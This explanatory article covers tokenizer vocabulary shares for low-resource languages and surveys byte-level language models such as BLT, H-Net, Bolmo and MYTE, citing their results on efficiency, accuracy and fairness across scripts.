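Meister and colleagues tested whether a larger share of the vocabulary helps a low-resource language. They built a tokenizer from a sample that reversed the usual proportions, so the languages with the least text in the model's training data had the most influence on the vocabulary. Tamil received the largest share. They then trained a model with this tokenizer on the usual mix of text, which contains very little Tamil.

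The new tokenizer used 62% fewer tokens for Tamil, but the model predicted Tamil much worse. The table shows the change in bits per byte compared with a tokenizer built from the usual proportions (higher is worse). The team ran the test with the study's usual repeated text and again with a larger collection that the models trained on only once.

| Language | Text read two or three times | Text read once |
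|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

For an average Bengali sentence of 356 bytes, the first column amounts to about 93 extra bits. The changes for Tamil and Bengali are about a hundred times larger than chance differences between training runs.

A shortage of text does not explain the result, since the model with the new tokenizer was trained on slightly more Tamil text than the other model. It was trained on fewer Tamil tokens, however, because each token covered more text. When the researchers added Tamil text to make the token counts equal, the penalty fell by about a third, to 0.181.

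They suspect overfitting. A long token occurs in fewer contexts than a short one, so a model that reads the same small collection repeatedly may memorize those contexts instead of learning how the token is generally used. The penalty is smaller when the model reads each text only once, which fits this explanation. But very rare tokens do not seem to be the main problem, as they account for at most 14% of the increase for Tamil. Tokens that were in both vocabularies and about equally common in training also became harder to predict, taking 1.61 times as many bits. Part of that could be a side effect of the new vocabulary. Once common words have their own tokens, the remaining short pieces occur mostly in rarer words, which are harder to predict.

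Developers are unlikely to reverse the proportions, but a milder change also failed to help. Meister and colleagues gave all 30 languages other than English equal shares and tested five kinds of tokenizer. With each kind, predictions for the 15 languages with the smallest original shares got worse on average, by 0.003 to 0.018 bits per byte.

The outcome might be different with more text. MoTo gives every language an equal number of entries and still improved most of them, but its 20 languages other than English averaged 3 billion training tokens each. It was also compared with Llama 3's tokenizer, not with one built from the usual proportions, so the two results do not contradict each other. Meister and colleagues used one model size and one vocabulary size, and they do not claim that a larger share is always harmful. But many low-resource languages have so little text that developers have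 to repeat it, and the penalty was largest when text was repeated.

Extra vocabulary for a language makes a model's predictions worse if the model has no training text in that language. Four of the tokenizers learned from a much wider range of languages, including many that the models never trained on. In 183 languages outside the models' training data, predictions with these tokenizers were on average 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte worse than with matching tokenizers that learned from the narrower range.

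Leaving a language out of the vocabulary also made predictions worse when the model did train on that language, so the best share for quality lies somewhere between none and the largest share that would still reduce token counts. But using fewer tokens lowers the bill even if the model hasn't learned them well. With the reversed tokenizer, a Tamil speaker who pays per token would pay 62% less for the same text and could fit 2.6 times as much into the context window, but the model would predict Tamil less well.

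Meister and colleagues recommend starting with each language's tokenizer share proportional to its share of the model's training text, and testing any change on the languages it is meant to help. Proportional shares leave much of the price gap between languages. To equalize bills without risking quality, a provider could collect more text in a language before enlarging its vocabulary, or keep the tokenizer and charge less per token for the languages it splits most.

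## The case for models that read bytes or characters

A vocabulary has limited room, so some words and names will always lack their own tokens, however fairly developers divide it. A byte-level model avoids this problem by reading the text's bytes directly, without merging them. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the model can have an entry for every one and represent text in any language. *Emily* is five bytes and *Emilee* is six, however common each name is.

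Small spelling changes also alter the input less for a model that reads bytes. *Doing* and *doin'* differ in one byte out of five. This doesn't guarantee that the model handles unusual spelling well. The byte-level model that Altıntaş and colleagues tested lost about as much accuracy on altered questions as several models with ordinary tokenizers.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes two models published in 2022 that use no tokenizer, CANINE, which reads Unicode characters, and ByT5, which reads UTF-8 bytes. The main drawback of this approach is that sequences are longer. An English token covers four to five bytes on average, so a model that reads one byte at a time needs four to five times as many steps for the same text.

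### Grouping bytes inside the model

Newer designs reduce this cost by doing most of the work on groups of bytes:

1. A small network reads the bytes and computes a set of numbers for each one, based on the bytes before it.
2. A rule decides where one group ends and the next begins.
3. The model combines each group into a single set of numbers, and a much larger network processes one set per group.
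4. Another small network uses the result to predict the next bytes, one at a time.

The cost of a text is then roughly

cost = groups × cost of the large network + bytes × cost of the small networks

Suppose the large network uses 100 units of compute per step and the small ones use 5 per byte. Running the large network on every byte of a 90-byte sentence would take 9,000 units. With the bytes split into 20 groups averaging 4.5 bytes, the total is 20 × 100 + 90 × 5 = 2,450. A model with ordinary tokens of the same average length would need about 2,000, so grouping removes most of the extra compute.

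Early versions used groups of a fixed size, which cut words at arbitrary places. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), introduced by Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues in 2024, starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. A separate small model estimates the probability of each possible next byte, and the uncertainty is

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

If 16 letters are equally likely at the start of a word, the uncertainty is 4 bits. After *elephan*, the letter *t* might have a probability of 99%, which leaves less than 0.1 bits. With a threshold of 2 bits, BLT would start a group at the beginning of the word but not before the final *t*. The large network therefore uses more computation where the text is less predictable.

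H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, has no separate model for this. It learns the boundaries together with everything else. For each byte, it compares the numbers from the first small network with those for the previous byte, after adjusting both with learned weights:

boundary score = (1 − similarity) ÷ 2

Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a new group starts when the score is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so the current group continues, while a similarity of −0.4 gives a score of 0.7, so a new group starts.

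Training makes many tiny adjustments, which is difficult when the model can only cut the text at a given point or leave it whole. H-Net avoids this problem by blending each group's result with earlier ones. If a group's boundary has a score of 0.7, the model uses 70% of that group's result and 30% of the previous blended result. A slight change in the score then slightly changes the predictions, so training can move the score in a useful direction. A second training goal steers the model toward a chosen number of groups, because otherwise it might keep every byte separate or merge too many.

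Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with a token-based model, using the same English text and the same computation per byte for both. At more than a billion parameters, the basic H-Net matched the token-based model. A version that combines groups of bytes into larger groups did as well on tasks as a token-based model twice its size. The benefit was larger in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. On a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, accuracy was 59.9% with tokens and 66.3% with H-Net.

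Results on tasks are better evidence here than bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte favors some tokenizers even before training. An untrained byte-level model gives all 256 bytes equal probability and scores 8 bits per byte, where lower is better. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries scores 15.6 bits per token, which at 4.6 bytes per token is only 3.4 bits per byte. Training presumably removes much of this advantage, but bits per byte can also be a poor guide to how well trained models do on tasks. When the same network was trained with 85 different tokenizers, the correlations between bits per byte and scores on four tests were only 0.02 to −0.30.

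### Converting a model that already works

Training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers convert existing ones. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) started with Olmo 3 7B, an open token-based model. They kept its large network and replaced the token input and output with small byte-level networks. They first trained only the new parts, which learned to group bytes as the old tokenizer would have. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training budget.

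Bolmo looks one byte ahead to decide where to end a group in a prompt. This lets it end a group after *flower* in *flowerbed* but not in *flowers*. The table shows average scores for Bolmo, the original model and a BLT model trained from scratch.

| Type of test | BLT 7B | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 49.3 | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| Programming | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.5 |
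| Mathematics | 15.7 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 49.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Other multiple choice | 56.6 | 75.8 | 77.7 |

Bolmo came close to the original Olmo 3 except in mathematics, and Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to further training in general, not to the switch to bytes. Bolmo's lead on spelling may come partly from the spelling exercises they added to its training text. BLT also reads bytes but did worse than Olmo 3 on spelling, so reading bytes does not by itself make a model good at spelling.

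A more radical conversion uses no groups. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8 27B from 248,320 entries to 384, made up of the 256 bytes plus special and reserved symbols. They kept the rest of the model's design and trained it further on about 7 gigabytes of Chinese and English. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes another new design that keeps every byte separate throughout the network.

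The converted Qwen model kept most of its ability. Without step-by-step reasoning, its score fell from 79.4% to 78.1% on a broad test of knowledge and from 88.1% to 83.4% on Chinese exam questions. It got better at manipulating letters and characters but worse at recalling facts about them. Its accuracy at picking the Chinese character that sounds like a given one fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. The conversion had split each Chinese character into three bytes, and Zhang and colleagues think the model had not fully relearned facts about the whole character.

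The model also became much slower. On the same chip, it wrote 7.7 Chinese characters per second instead of 33.1, and 24.3 English characters instead of 115.4. Zhang and colleagues estimate that predicting several bytes at once would bring Chinese output for a single user back to 70% to 80% of the original rate. For models that group bytes, *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this method that fits the number of predicted bytes to each group.

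Removing the vocabulary did not make the Qwen model fairer to other languages. In a test of 22 languages, with three questions each, it copied a sentence correctly in all of them, but its translations and answers were adequate in only 11, compared with 21 for the original model. Greek, Korean, Thai and Hebrew were among the languages in which it did poorly, and when asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the further training, which included only Chinese and English. The test is too small to measure the damage precisely, but it shows that a model can receive every byte of a language and still write it badly.

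### Hindi still takes more bytes

The main objection to byte-level models is that byte counts are also uneven across scripts. UTF-8 uses three bytes for a Khmer or Devanagari character and one for a basic Latin letter. Eight of the 24 bits in a three-byte character only mark where the character begins and continues, so a third of the space does not help identify the character.

The difference persists over whole sentences. In *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026) measured translations of the same 1,004 sentences. English averaged 129 bytes per sentence, and Hindi took 2.59 times as many, or about 334. The table shows the effect on a model that groups bytes.

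| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in an average sentence | 129 | 334 |
| Groups, at 4.5 bytes each | 29 | 74 |
| Bytes per group needed for 29 groups | 4.5 | 11.7 |

Hindi takes 2.59 times as many bytes as English to express the same content, and dividing the bytes into groups of equal size leaves that ratio unchanged. To remove the gap, a model would have to form Hindi groups of nearly four characters each. Without grouping, a transformer would also compare 2.59² = 6.7 times as many pairs of bytes for Hindi as for English. Chinese takes only 0.94 times as many bytes as English.

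Grouping can make the inequality worse. Bolmo's developers used the same method to convert Qwen3 8B into a model called Bwen. In *The Right Byte First*, Kim (2026) examined where Bwen ends its groups in 18 languages that Qwen3's tokenizer splits heavily. In each language, Bwen ended groups at 97% or more of the tokenizer's cuts. The next table covers 17 languages, including Khmer, and most of them are among those 18. All 17 use scripts from the Brahmic family, which includes Devanagari.

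| Units per Unicode character | 17 languages | English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| Groups in Bwen | 1.27 | 0.21 | 6.19 |
| Groups without cuts inside written characters | 0.47 | 0.21 | 2.25 |

Bwen puts almost five characters in a group for English but less than one for these languages, so its large network treats English and these languages more unequally than raw bytes would. Bwen no longer uses the vocabulary for its input, but it learned its group boundaries from that vocabulary.

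The last row shows one possible remedy, training the model without cuts that separate a letter from its vowel sign or divide a single character. Kim calculated the effect but did not train a full model this way. UTF-8 can also cause errors, because a Devanagari vowel sign and a new letter start with the same byte. A model that looks only one byte ahead can't always determine whether the written character continues. Kim tested an encoding that uses two bytes for such characters and puts the more informative one first. In small networks trained to find the boundaries, the error rate fell from 8.76% to 0.06%. Kim's encoding also reduces the byte ratio in the table from 2.71 to 1.86.

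### Short codes for parts of words

Morphology-driven byte encoding (MYTE), which Tomasz Limisiewicz and colleagues proposed in 2024, goes further by replacing the codes for characters with codes for meaningful parts of words. A program finds common parts in each language's text, such as stems and endings, and assigns each one a short sequence of bytes. In the standard design, every language gets 4,096 parts, so that large languages don't get more than small ones.

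The Hindi word दुकानें ("shops") consists of a stem and a plural ending. It has seven characters and takes 21 bytes in UTF-8. If the stem and the ending each had a three-byte code, the word would take six bytes. Across 99 languages, MYTE, which gives word parts their own codes, shortened the text by from 1% for Vietnamese and Chinese to nearly 70% for Burmese. The most any language needed was 1.7 times as many bytes as English, compared with 3.5 times in UTF-8. A language without a list of word parts would not get this benefit.

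### Eleven languages of Southeast Asia

In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (June 2026) compared MYTE and BLT with ordinary BPE and parity-aware BPE, which chooses each merge to benefit the worst-served language. With each method, they trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 million sentences in 11 languages common in Southeast Asia, including English and Chinese. For BLT, the token premium below counts groups of bytes. Translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

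| | BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token premium | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (guessing: 33.3%) | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Cause and effect (guessing: 50%) | 61.0% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| Choosing a story's ending (guessing: 50%) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 50.6% | 56.5% |
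| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that MYTE is best at semantic reasoning and attribute this to its use of meaningful word parts. Their conclusion about reasoning is based on the first of the three tests. Ordinary BPE came first on the other two, while MYTE came third on cause and effect and did no better than guessing on story endings. MYTE's lead in translation is clearer, though most scores for Burmese, Khmer and Lao were below 4 with every method.

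MYTE has a low premium because it encodes languages fairly evenly, but it uses many units for all of them. It needed 269 billion units for the training text, compared with 72 billion for BPE, and training therefore took more than four times as long. MYTE also did worse in English, the largest language, scoring 44.5% on HellaSwag compared with 54.4% for BPE.

BLT had the highest premium even though it has no fixed vocabulary. Lee and colleagues think the small model that places its boundaries was trained on too little text in low-resource languages. English made up 60% of its training text, and Lao only 236 sentences out of a million. A model trained on so little Lao will predict most Lao bytes poorly and keep starting new groups. UTF-8 can't be the whole reason, because the premium averaged 2.36 even for Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, which use Latin letters. When the average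 group size rose from 4.5 to 8 bytes, the premium rose from 2.87 to 3.06.

BLT's developers had reported much better results. Their model matched one with Llama 3's tokenizer while using up to 50% less computation to run, and it translated into English slightly better. Lee and colleagues' models were small, and about 90% of their training text was English, so a larger or more balanced BLT might do better. They also trained only one model per method, so they didn't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. They recommend parity-aware BPE for the region, or MYTE where translation matters most and the budget allows it.

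Boundaries learned from text in the language being processed can work well. *H-Net++* (2025) reports a version of H-Net for Persian whose groups matched the boundaries between meaningful parts of words with a score of 73.8%, compared with 68.4% for the original design. The model also predicted Persian text better than a Persian GPT-2, with 1.18 bits per byte against 1.34. It was built only for Persian, so it did not also have to learn the patterns of English.

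### Tokens, bytes and pixels

A few models avoid text encodings by reading an image of the text. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues compared this approach with tokens and bytes across 13 languages and five scripts. They trained very small networks to compress each sentence into a list of numbers, and varied the list's length to see how much information it could hold. They tested every method on the same sentences and list lengths.

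The table shows results with the longest list, which has 256 numbers. The first three rows give the share of sentences the network matched correctly. The last row gives an F1 score for sorting sentences into seven topics.

| Task | Tokens | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the original sentence, five Latin-script languages | 98% | 83% | 99% |
| Matching translations, five Latin-script languages | 27% | 45% | 8% |
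| Matching translations, five languages in five scripts | 14% | 15% | 3% |
| Identifying the topic, Chinese | 63% | 46% | 36% |

Byte-level networks were best at matching translations, but their advantage nearly vanished when each language had a different script. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the network was using similar spellings, which related words share only if their languages share an alphabet. Across five scripts, the byte-level network scored one percentage point higher than the token-based one but took 4.2 times as much computation to train. The languages whose text ordinary tokenizers split most heavily often have their own scripts, so they may benefit least from this advantage.

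Tokens were best for identifying topics in every group of languages, probably because a single token can carry a whole word's meaning. Pixels did unusually well at identifying topics in Chinese, where a character often stands for a unit of meaning. Sequence length did not predict which method would do best. These networks had fewer than 14 million parameters, were trained on 701 sentences per language and did not generate text, so the ranking may not carry over to large language models.

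### Products, refusals and names

Byte-level models have not replaced token-based models in the main commercial products. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used tokens made of words or word fragments. The flagship models that Silfverström measured in November 2026 also seem to use such tokens, since their premiums for Swedish are far higher than byte counts would give. Zhang and colleagues deployed their converted model and then found repeated phrases in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% of a commercial model's answers to the same questions.

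No one seems to have published a test of whether byte-level models have a smaller refusal gap. Lee and colleagues gave their models no safety training, so those models could not show a refusal gap. Comparing Qwen3.8 before and after its conversion would be a start, but only in Chinese and English, because the conversion made the model worse in so many other languages.

None of these studies tested byte-level models for name bias either. Nayeem and Rafiei's matched names would suit such a test. If a model trained on bytes from the start still treated *Emily* and *Emilee* differently, token splitting could not be the reason, and familiarity or the associations of the spelling would be more likely explanations. The choice of model would matter. Bolmo adds the old model's numbers for the longest token ending at each byte, so a name that once had its own token would keep some of that advantage.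 BLT would probably divide rare names into more groups of bytes than common ones, because the letters in rare names are harder to predict.
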